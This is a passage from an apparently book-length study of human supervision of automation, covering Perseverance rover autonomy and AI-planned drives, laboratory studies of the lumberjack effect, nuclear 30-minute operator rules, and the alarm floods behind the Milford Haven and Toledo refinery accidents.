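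Human supervisors violate nearly all of the theorem's assumptions. They get a whole picture rather than the answer to one question, and have to find the part that matters. They also forget, react late and make rough corrections. When something breaks, they first have to work out what kind of fault it is, while the theorem assumes this is known in advance. The theorem also guarantees only that the error will not grow for ever, which is not enough if it settles at 2 metres in a corridor 1 metre wide. The minimum rate is useful for ruling designs out, much like the 2W rule for how often to look at a dial, but a supervisor who receives just over one bit per doubling time will almost certainly fail.

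Sending more data per second does not make up for a delay. If an error doubles every second and a correction takes 3 seconds to arrive, the error will have grown to eight times its original size by then, whether the link carries ten bits per second or ten million.

### Orders once a day

Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a delay of about twenty minutes, which fits December 2025, when Mars was almost on the far side of the Sun.

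The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has a top speed of 4.2 cm per second. At that speed, with Mars at its average distance from Earth, the rover would travel about 63 metres between photographing a rock in its path and receiving an order to stop, even if an operator sent the order as soon as the picture arrived.

The signal delay is a small part of the wait. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes the planning cycle. After a drive, the rover sends back its final position, reports of any faults, and pictures of its surroundings. An analyst checks whether anything stopped the drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground, and whether any hazards are visible nearby, and then gives a "go" or "no-go". Planners draw the next route, and the rover drives it on the following Martian day, or sol, which is about 40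 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The team works five days a week, so Friday's plan usually covers three sols. The sampling interval is therefore one to three days.

Even then, the team sees only part of what happened. The rover takes about one pair of pictures per metre for navigation, but the team usually retrieves only every fifth pair because the link to Earth cannot carry them all.

Sometimes the planners do not know where the rover is when they plan its next drive. In April 2022, working hours on Earth no longer lined up with daytime on Mars, and the results of each drive arrived after the planning shift had ended. The planners resent the previous day's route with more waypoints added to the end, and the rover continued along it from wherever it had stopped. It covered 699.9 metres over three sols this way.

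### What the rover decides for itself

Planners give the rover waypoints, typically 100 to 120 metres apart, and mark areas it must avoid. Software called AutoNav finds the path between waypoints. It builds a map of the ground ahead from pairs of pictures and steers around rocks and steep places. At the same time, the rover compares successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved, since its wheels slip, a technique called visual odometry.

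The earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity could also navigate autonomously, but they had to pause for about two minutes at each step to process images. Perseverance has a second computer for this, so it can usually process images while driving. According to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026), Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

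That 90% needs some unpacking. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down the rover's first 42.3 km by driving mode:

| Mode | What the rover does about hazards | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards and forbidden areas | 31.9 km | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the planners' path but stops at a hazard | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the planners' path without acting on its map | 9.9 km | 23% |

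The rover chose its own path over only about three-quarters of the distance. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, explain that the higher figure also counts unguarded drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but people had chosen the path.

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, 403 of them in its fully autonomous mode. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that the drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, an average of 2.6 cm per second. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest total distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 km in five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost fifteen years to set its record.

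### When it stops and waits

Most autonomous drives end because time runs out. The motors have to warm up in the morning, and late in the day the low Sun spoils the pictures, so during the 2022 campaign the planners never had more than four and a quarter hours of driving time per sol.

The rover also stops when it cannot establish that it is safe to go on. One weekend in March 2022, it had to pass between two craters that planners had marked as forbidden. It had driven about 470 metres since its last commands, and its estimate of its own position had become too uncertain to guarantee that it would miss both. It stopped 14 metres into that sol's drive. The planners had expected this, and after they received new pictures, the rover drove 245 metres the next sol.

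The rover also stops if its wheels slip too much, if a motor draws too much current, or if visual odometry fails repeatedly. In late 2024 it reached 75 metres of ground with too few features for the software to track, which accounted for 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. After two drives had stopped there, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful position check every 20 metres, or about eight minutes of driving at top speed. They chose 20 metres because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to dig itself in.

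The team knew how far the rover could drive in error before the harm became permanent, and it set the interval between checks, in metres, to match.

Cautious limits on automation can leave people with more work. AutoNav originally would not drive on any slope above 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. For two months in 2024, the terrain was too steep or too rocky for AutoNav's settings, and planners had to guide the rover by hand. The team ran simulations before it raised the limits, and the rover has since driven itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees. When the team installed new driving software in August 2025, it kept new features switched off until engineers had finished testing them on Earth.

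The team is also trying to remove one reason for stopping, the rover's need for help from Earth to find its position. On 2 February 2026, at the end of a 159-metre drive, Perseverance found its own position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The processor for this job has faulty memory, so the rover repeated the calculation and accepted an answer only when two runs agreed. Maimone and colleagues expect the method to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

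### Routes drawn by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned, a job people normally do. JPL used Anthropic's Claude to study orbital images and slope data, pick out features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and place the waypoints.

The model planned the route, but AutoNav still chose the detailed path on Mars. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The planning was at about level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, because the computer selected the route and people checked it before it was sent to Mars. JPL hopes that such tools will help rovers make kilometre-scale drives with less work for operators.

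Two drives are little evidence of how often the model would plan a bad route. They were still a sensible place to start, because planning happens while the rover is standing still. A reviewer then has time to examine the route, which they wouldn't have once the rover was heading for a rock. If they needed another hour, the mission would lose only some driving time.

### Why nobody has to watch

Supervisors on Earth cannot react in time to stop a Mars rover from driving into a rock. At top speed, the rover reaches a rock one metre ahead in 24 seconds, and the supervisors check on it once a day at best.

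Operators on Earth don't have to close the fast control loop because the rover's onboard computer does, as Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed. The rover's low speed gives the computer time. Even when driving itself, Perseverance needs only about one pair of pictures per metre, or one pair every 24 seconds at top speed, whereas a car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres per second.

When the onboard checks fail or find no safe path, the rover stops, which increases H, the time to harm, from seconds to days or more. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a rover on firm ground can stop and wait without getting into worse trouble. In January 2025, when wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL, the team suspended operations for twelve days while the rover waited on Mars, then resumed work.

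Mistaken stops also usually lose only about a day of driving, so the designers can make the rover stop whenever it is unclear whether driving on is safe. There is nobody on Mars for the rover to injure, and the worst outcome is the loss of an expensive machine.

People still do much to keep the rover safe, but they do it before the drive. AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground and cannot detect soft sand, so planners have to mark likely traps. For the 2022 campaign they chose a 4.8 km route around a field of sand ripples instead of a 2.4 km route straight across. The rover's good record is therefore partly due to routes that suited it. Planners can also misjudge the terrain. In autumn 2024 they expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, but the rover's wheels slipped so badly that many drives ended early.

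Some stops can also damage the rover. In 2023 and 2024 some of the steering motors jammed against rocks, and the brakes closed before the motors had slowed down, which can damage both. Verma and colleagues report that the mission allows each motor five of these hard stops in its lifetime, and one motor had three within 156 sols. No onboard check would have recognised the trend, but it developed over months, so people who looked once a day had plenty of time to catch it. They halted driving, traced the problem to pairs of brakes that shared a control channel, and sent new settings that slowed a struggling motor gently before it stalled. Those settings later caused needless stops, and the team had to adjust them again.

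## Laboratory tests of taking over from different levels of automation

When a rover stops on Mars, its supervisors have at least a day to find out why, while an air traffic controller or a plant operator may have only a minute. If Bainbridge was right about operators who are out of the loop, they need longer to understand and correct a fault (U and I in the time budget) when the machine has been doing more of the work. Psychologists have tested this by giving people some automation, letting it fail and measuring how well they cope.

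### From watching to partial control

In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) recount early experiments in which people who watched a machine control something reacted to faults more slowly and less accurately than people who controlled it by hand. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, in which people without pilot training looked for engine faults in a simple flight simulation. Participants found more than 70% of the faults by hand. They did much worse when an automatic system looked for the faults and they had to catch its mistakes while also steering and managing the fuel. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. Presumably, participants with the other tasks had moved their attention to the steering and the fuel, and freeing attention for other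 tasks is the usual reason for automating one.

Having too little to do causes a different problem. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made to speed, altitude, heading or wing flaps. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. The longer people had waited for a change, the more slowly they responded and the less they looked around the display. People in the dial experiments were too busy for this effect to appear.

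Most automation falls somewhere between manual control and only watching. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris compared five ways of dividing a navigation task between a person and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. The person chose alone, chose with the program's advice, had to approve the program's choice, could veto it, or had no say.

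Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Full automation lowered awareness and slowed decisions the most, and both effects were smaller when people kept partial control. Endsley and Kiris thought this happened mainly because people shifted from active to passive thinking, since a person who only watches a decision does not have to work through the information behind it.

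Endsley and David Kaber then tested how the effects of automation depend on which part of the work the computer takes over, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a fast-changing control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and divided these functions between person and computer in various ways. Thirty people took part, and the automation failed several times. While the automation was working, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover when it failed. Letting the computer select the option improved performance only slightly, though people reported less workload and had higher situation awareness. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

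The 1995 explanation doesn't easily explain the higher awareness. If watching passively reduces awareness, people should know less about the situation when a computer makes the choices for them, but here they knew more. Perhaps not having to choose left them more attention for observing the situation.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked working by hand lowest, and ranked automation higher if it did more within one stage of a task or took over later stages. A medical computer that recommends a treatment therefore ranks above one that only makes a diagnosis and below one that also gives the drug.

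For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation. It is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
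| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse once it failed. Onnasch and her colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Each step up in automation seemed to bring some gain and some risk, so they also rejected the popular advice that a medium level is best.

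None of the measures used all 18 experiments, and the result for failures comes from only nine. Five of these found worse recovery with more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found better recovery. In a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if automation made no difference. A two-sided test gives about 6%, just over the usual limit of 5%. The evidence that more automation improves performance in normal running is much stronger.

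The correlations also don't show how large the effects were. Onnasch and her colleagues gave two conditions different ranks if they differed significantly, so a significant delay of one second counts the same as a delay of one minute. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. They had little choice, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, but values for U or I can't be taken from this analysis.

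Onnasch and her colleagues claimed that recovery gets sharply worse when automation goes from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Six of the experiments compared conditions on both sides of that line, and in these the correlation between the level of automation and recovery was −0.90. They argued that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advised designers who worry about recovery to leave people some part in both choosing and carrying out actions.

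The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1.00, and two authors of the meta-analysis had worked on both experiments. Endsley and Kaber's experiment also points to a different threshold, between choosing an action and carrying it out. The claim may still be right, but designers shouldn't treat the threshold as established.

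### Nuclear operators in a realistic simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured recovery from a failure. It found no relation between recovery and the degree of automation.

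Ranking the conditions is also much easier in a laboratory, where the experimenter has built the levels, than in a plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe trying to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios from 1998 by how much the automatic devices had done. They could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. Several airlines had similar trouble, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They defined levels of automation for their pilots but later dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many different combinations.

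Jamieson and Skraaning also went back to experiments where they could expect operators to fall out of the loop. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched awareness scores, task performance, recordings and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track. They flagged 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

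Two further experiments tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task step by step and can carry out some of the steps. In the earlier experiment, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. It was a weak test of expertise because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the system.

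Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They report that awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. They found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure, and warned designers against applying the model to complex work.

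Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the procedure program kept working normally. A working program should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and the more the program does, the more it should help.

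They also objected that the awareness test asked operators how important various readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and with only eight crews in each arm, it could have missed a real effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack model, with more out-of-the-loop difficulty reported at higher levels of automation.

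Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), but the objection about the valve is hard to answer. It is useful to know whether automated procedures leave a crew less able to handle a fault in the plant, and their experiment gives some reason to think they don't. The experiment did not test how the same crew would manage if the program misled them.

The student experiments did test failures of the automation itself, but on tasks that people can learn in a few hours. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because an experienced operator has more knowledge to fall back on than a student but also more skill to lose.

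### Twelve seconds in an air traffic simulation

A more recent experiment measured the penalty in seconds. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students act as air traffic controllers for three half-hour sessions, typically with eight aircraft on the map. Over the sessions, 30 pairs of aircraft at the same altitude were heading for a conflict, defined as coming within 5 nautical miles of each other.

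Half of the students had automation that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, the automation only highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would actually come too close and then step in. Both versions missed the same six conflicts. No alarm sounded when this happened, so the students were worse off than a driver whose car alerts them to take over.

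| | Automation resolves conflicts | Automation highlights possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve a missed conflict | 12.1 seconds longer | Shorter |
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Needless interventions | Fewer | More |
| Trust in the automation | Higher | Lower |

The delay is a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect, but it matters more in air traffic than that label suggests. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, so two flying head-on would close 3.4 of the 5 miles they are supposed to keep between them. Correcting a conflict took only a few clicks, so most of the extra time probably went on noticing and judging it. In the time budget, the delay therefore adds more to S and U than to I.

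Some of the difference may come from caution. The students with highlighting also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely, so they may have been more willing to act on weak evidence. They had also been resolving conflicts by hand, while the other group had done little beyond accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them on. One version only pointed out pairs of aircraft, while the other both chose and carried out the solution, so the experiment can't show whether people were slower because they had stopped choosing solutions or because they had stopped carrying them out.

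The automation was also unusually unreliable. It missed one conflict in five, or one every 15 minutes on average, so the students soon had reason to expect more misses. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators come to underestimate the chance of a failure. A controller facing the first failure in years could easily lose more than 12 seconds.

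Griffiths and colleagues hoped to predict these lapses so that automation could adjust to the person's state. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue and trust on a ten-point scale. When their workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch a conflict the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.75. One extra point of fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4. Students caught more conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust was associated with slower responses, and fatigue was sometimes associated with faster ones. Until such results are more consistent, it would be rash to use them to adjust how much the automation does.

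### Showing people what the automation is doing

If people recover badly because they have lost track of what is happening, a better display might help without giving any work back to them. A NASA presentation concludes that transparency can reduce the greater problems that come with more automation. A transparent display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend towards better awareness and performance when systems were more transparent. In several, people judging a computer's proposals accepted more of the good ones and rejected more of the bad ones when they could see the reasoning. Drone supervisors understood the situation better when the display showed the drone's past and planned path.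 Only two experiments found that the extra information increased workload. However, 12 of the 17 used people without relevant expertise, and some had as few as ten participants.

The most informative cases are three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators in nuclear control rooms. In two of them, the displays showed automatic activity beside the pump, valve or other component concerned, and the operators reported less workload, responded faster to disturbances and noticed more deviations. Operators' awareness improved only when spoken messages explained both what equipment had failed and why.

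In the third experiment, a single automatic agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens listed what it had done and was about to do. These screens brought no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant less. One likely reason, as in the dial experiments, is that looking at one display leaves less time for the others. Operators can read information beside a component with almost no extra looking, but reading a separate page about the agent takes time away from watching the plant.

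This evidence doesn't settle whether good displays remove the penalty for more automation. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the display and the degree of automation and then make the automation fail. Most of the experiments in the review did not do this. People judged proposals in six of them and only watched in another six. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for an effect of displays in their 18 experiments and found none, but they thought they had too little data to rule one out.

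Supervisors could also feel what the automation is doing. A driver who steers by hand knows how the wheel moves before the car responds, while someone who only watches the road has to wait for the car to turn. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried to give supervisors this advance knowledge through a joystick that moves under their hand.

The idea rests on the same rule as the arm in the earlier example, which moved towards its target at a speed proportional to the error. If a cursor follows a target in this way, its commanded speed shows how far away the target is:

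distance to target = commanded speed ÷ K

With K = 4.3, the value Gilbert and colleagues used in a simulation, a command to move at 8.6 cm per second means the target is about 2 cm ahead. A supervisor who knows the command can therefore tell where the cursor is going before it gets there. In the simulation, this cut the typical error in locating the target by about 30%.

They then tested ten people, who saw a cursor and three moving targets and had to press a key to show which target the cursor was following. An experimenter steered the cursor, playing the part of the automation.

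| What the supervisor had besides the screen | Time on the correct target | Delay after a switch of target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Sight of the moving joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| A hand on the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only significant difference was in accuracy, between feeling the joystick and seeing it. The difference between feeling the joystick and having nothing, which matters most to a designer, was not significant. However, the experimenter also steered less accurately in the trials with the moving joystick, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Some participants found the sight of the joystick distracting and others ignored it. A gain of a tenth of a second would be useful to someone sharing the controls of a fast vehicle, but it is very small compared with the 12 seconds in the air traffic experiment. Nobody in Gilbert's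 experiment had to take over, so it is still unknown whether a hand on the controls would shorten a real recovery.

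## Nuclear and refinery control rooms: time for operators and limits on alarms

In the air traffic experiment, more automation delayed the students by 12 seconds after a failure. Nuclear regulators allow for much longer delays. They expect a reactor to protect itself for about the first half-hour of an accident, so that its safety does not depend on how quickly the operators work out what has happened. In oil refineries, an operator's response to an alarm is often part of the protection, and engineers have tried to limit how many alarms one person gets.

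### Half an hour without operators

A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as pressure and neutron flux (which indicates how fast the reaction is running) with set limits. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system shuts down the reactor, starts emergency cooling or takes another protective action.

Germany's Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA) sets requirements for reactor protection systems in rule KTA 3501. Under KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), protective actions should start automatically. Designers may let operators start, interrupt or reset these actions only in justified exceptional cases. If controlling an accident requires manual action, the plant must be able to go 30 minutes without it. The rule allows exceptions for very rare events, such as an external hazard during refuelling. The current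 edition is KTA's *Reactor protection system and surveillance devices of the safety system* (2015).

British inspectors apply the same half-hour rule, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the reasoning in its guide for them, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Regulators chose the figure because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face a mass of alarms and do not yet know what is wrong. The rule therefore protects the plant from hasty operators as well as slow ones. It is not based on measurements of how long operators take, which would differ for every fault and every plant.

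Operators may still act sooner, either by starting a safety system by hand if they see the need before the instruments detect it or by stepping in if the system fails. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because a misleading reading suggested that the reactor's cooling system was too full, and part of the core melted.

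ONR's timeline for a fault closely resembles the time budget, with an alarm in place of regular looks. It differs in U, which here covers noticing the alarm, diagnosing the fault and planning a response. U must be at least 30 minutes, even if designers estimate that a crew needs only 10 to understand a fault, and they use their own estimate if it is longer.

Regulators differ on when the half-hour starts. ONR counts from when the operators get an indication, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event. If the instruments take five minutes to show a fault, designers can rely on operator action from 35 minutes after the event under ONR's reading and from 30 minutes under the association's.

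ONR accepts less than half an hour for simple jobs. A crane driver in a nuclear plant is already watching the load, can see the few things that might go wrong, and has the same remedy for all of them, which is to stop the crane. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room, because someone has to walk to the equipment.

### When a plant may count on a person

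Many early reactors in the United States depended on prompt action by their operators. According to *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), operators at some plants had to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and how long they had depended on the size of the break. The NRC identified the lack of a time criterion as an issue in 1978.

Designers used the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), to decide whether an action could be left to an operator or had to be automatic. Unlike the German rule, the standard considers how likely the accident is, and sets shorter times for common events than for rare ones. These times are minimums for design and do not describe how fast real crews are. The latest edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at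 Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in 2024, also covers how a plant should calculate, test and track the times.

Digital protection systems have given plants a new reason to rely on people. Several channels may run the same software, so one hidden flaw could disable them all together. A plant can propose its operators as the backup, and the NRC then has to decide whether to credit the action, which means letting the plant count on it in the safety analysis. Guidance for this decision now forms part of the human factors chapter of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. The test is

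time available > time required + margin

Engineers calculate the time available with a model of the accident. They estimate the time required by listing every step of the task, then check that estimate by having real crews work through the accident in a plant simulator, from the first alarm to the final action. Each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available, and the crews' average time must not exceed the original estimate. For manual actions during a fire, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as fully as possible.

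Both times are uncertain, and commenters on the NRC's 2009 draft of the guidance asked for more help in dealing with that uncertainty. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so they probably respond faster than they would on an ordinary night. The margin has to cover this difference as well as the uncertainty.

An invented example, based on the cooling problem from 1978, shows how the two approaches can give different results. After a pipe breaks, pumps send water into the reactor from a tank that holds 1,500 cubic metres. Before the tank runs dry, someone has to switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the building. A large break drains the tank at 60 cubic metres a minute and a small one at 15. An alarm sounds as soon as the pipe breaks. The crew needs 10 minutes to understand the situation and 5 to operate the controls, and the valves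 take 1 minute to move.

| Minutes after the alarm | Large break | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Tank runs dry | 25 | 100 |
| Crew finishes, by its own times (10 + 5 + 1) | 16 | 16 |
| Earliest finish that the 30-minute rule allows (30 + 5 + 1) | 36 | 36 |
| Decision under the 30-minute rule | Automatic | Manual action acceptable |

In a large break, a typical crew would have 9 minutes to spare, and a regulator who compares time available with time required might accept that. But if a crew took 20 minutes over the diagnosis instead of 10, it would finish a minute after the tank ran dry. The 30-minute rule requires designers to either automate the switch or fit a tank of more than 2,160 cubic metres, enough for 36 minutes, so they don't have to argue about how slow a crew might be. A bigger tank is a good solution because it lengthens H, and ONR's guide mentions extra cooling water for this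 purpose.

The small break leaves more than an hour to spare, but the plant would still need the automatic switch or the bigger tank because the same pumps and valves have to handle both breaks.

### Milford Haven, 1994

Neither approach helps if the crew cannot find the fault in time. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the catalytic cracker, a large unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the first disturbances, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the unit and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

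According to the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve on the outlet of a column was shut when the control system indicated that it was open, and the operators kept pumping liquid in. When the column was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, a pipe that carries unwanted gas to be burned off. The pipe could not withstand the liquid and broke.

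The operators could have caught the problem by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out. Their screens had no overview of the process that would have made this comparison easy, and the alarms left them little time to make it. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system had about 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority, so the operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority. KTA 3501, by contrast, reserves its highest class of alarm for cases in which operators must start a protective action within a set time.

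The dial experiments showed that a glance takes about 0.4 seconds, so the operators had time to look at every alarm but not to investigate them. S was close to zero and H was measured in hours, so the time budget failed at U.

The operators could also have stopped feeding the unit without first diagnosing the problem. HSE criticised the attempts to keep it running when it should have been shut down.

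### How many alarms are too many

After Milford Haven, alarm limits became a standard part of control-room engineering. The two most important documents are publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, and standard 18.2 of the International Society of Automation (ISA). The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) compared them for its report on a later refinery fire, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The limits below are for one operator.

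| Alarms in 10 minutes | Seconds per alarm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Under 60 | An alarm flood, by the usual definition |
| 20 to 100 | 30 to 6 | Hard to cope with after an upset (EEMUA) |
| More than 100 | Under 6 | Excessive, and the operator will very likely give up on the alarm system (EEMUA) |

ISA-18.2 also recommends that a system should be in flood for less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. It recommends that plants record the number of floods and the duration and peak alarm rate of each, but it sets no targets for these.

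CSB found that several of the industry bodies that agree on ten alarms in ten minutes simply refer to ISA-18.2, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that figure. One of them, a consortium of companies that studies abnormal situations in process plants, states without qualification that about ten in ten minutes is the most that people can analyse and react to, but CSB accepts that the number varies with the plant, the job and the person.

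The limit is best understood as a rough allowance of one minute per alarm. That is plausibly enough time for a familiar alarm with a known response, but far too little to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, for which nuclear regulators allow half an hour. Both figures can be reasonable because a single fault often sets off dozens of alarms, most of which need no separate response once the operator has found the cause. In a flood of alarms, the operator may spend all the available time on individual alarms and never find the cause.

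### Toledo, 2022

The fire that CSB investigated happened on 20 September 2022, 28 years after Milford Haven, at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. BP operated the refinery and owned it jointly with Husky. By then the limits on alarms were well established, and BP's own guidance defined an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

A leak that morning had forced an emergency shutdown of a unit that treats naphtha, a flammable liquid. The unit upstream of it kept running, and its naphtha had to go somewhere else. The evening then went as follows:

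- 5:41 pm: With a drum of naphtha overfilling, an operator in the control room opened a valve that sent the liquid to a tower in another part of the refinery. The tower was handling only vapour at the time. It overflowed into a drum that normally holds fuel gas for the furnaces and boilers.
- 6:10 pm: A high-level alarm went off for the fuel gas drum.
- 6:17 pm: A second alarm showed that the level was higher still, and a control-room operator radioed the staff outside.
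- 6:46 pm: Two employees had been draining the drum as fast as they could, and had let naphtha out onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both. They were brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey.

From 6:10 to 6:17 the console produced 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. The alarm for the drum was colour-coded as high priority, but seven minutes passed before it led to a radio call. The operators had to take over work from the automatic controls when they were least able to do it. One told the investigators that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

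| Period | Alarms | Average seconds per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 2.4 |
| Toledo, 12 hours up to the fire | 3,712 | 11.6 |
| Toledo, first drum alarm to the radio call | 55 | 8.7 |
| Toledo, busiest 10 minutes of the evening shift | 281 | 2.1 |

At its worst, the Toledo console was slightly busier than the one at Milford Haven, and its alarm flood lasted nearly 12 hours, with only two ten-minute breaks.

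The operators had 65 minutes between the opening of the valve and the fire, and 36 minutes after the first drum alarm, which is longer than the 30 minutes in the nuclear rule. Closing the valve would have stopped the flow. CSB thinks operators with fewer alarms might have traced the naphtha to its source and closed the valve, but it can't be sure. It names the release of naphtha onto the ground as the immediate cause and the alarm flood as one of several contributing factors. Toledo is a reason not to treat the 30-minute rule as a guarantee that half an hour is enough. ONR tells its inspectors that time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one.

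The time budget also doesn't account for corrections that do harm. Liquid in the fuel gas drum was dangerous because it could reach the furnaces, but the two men died because of how they tried to remove it. CSB found that the refinery had no written instructions for dealing with a high liquid level in that drum, so the men had to improvise.

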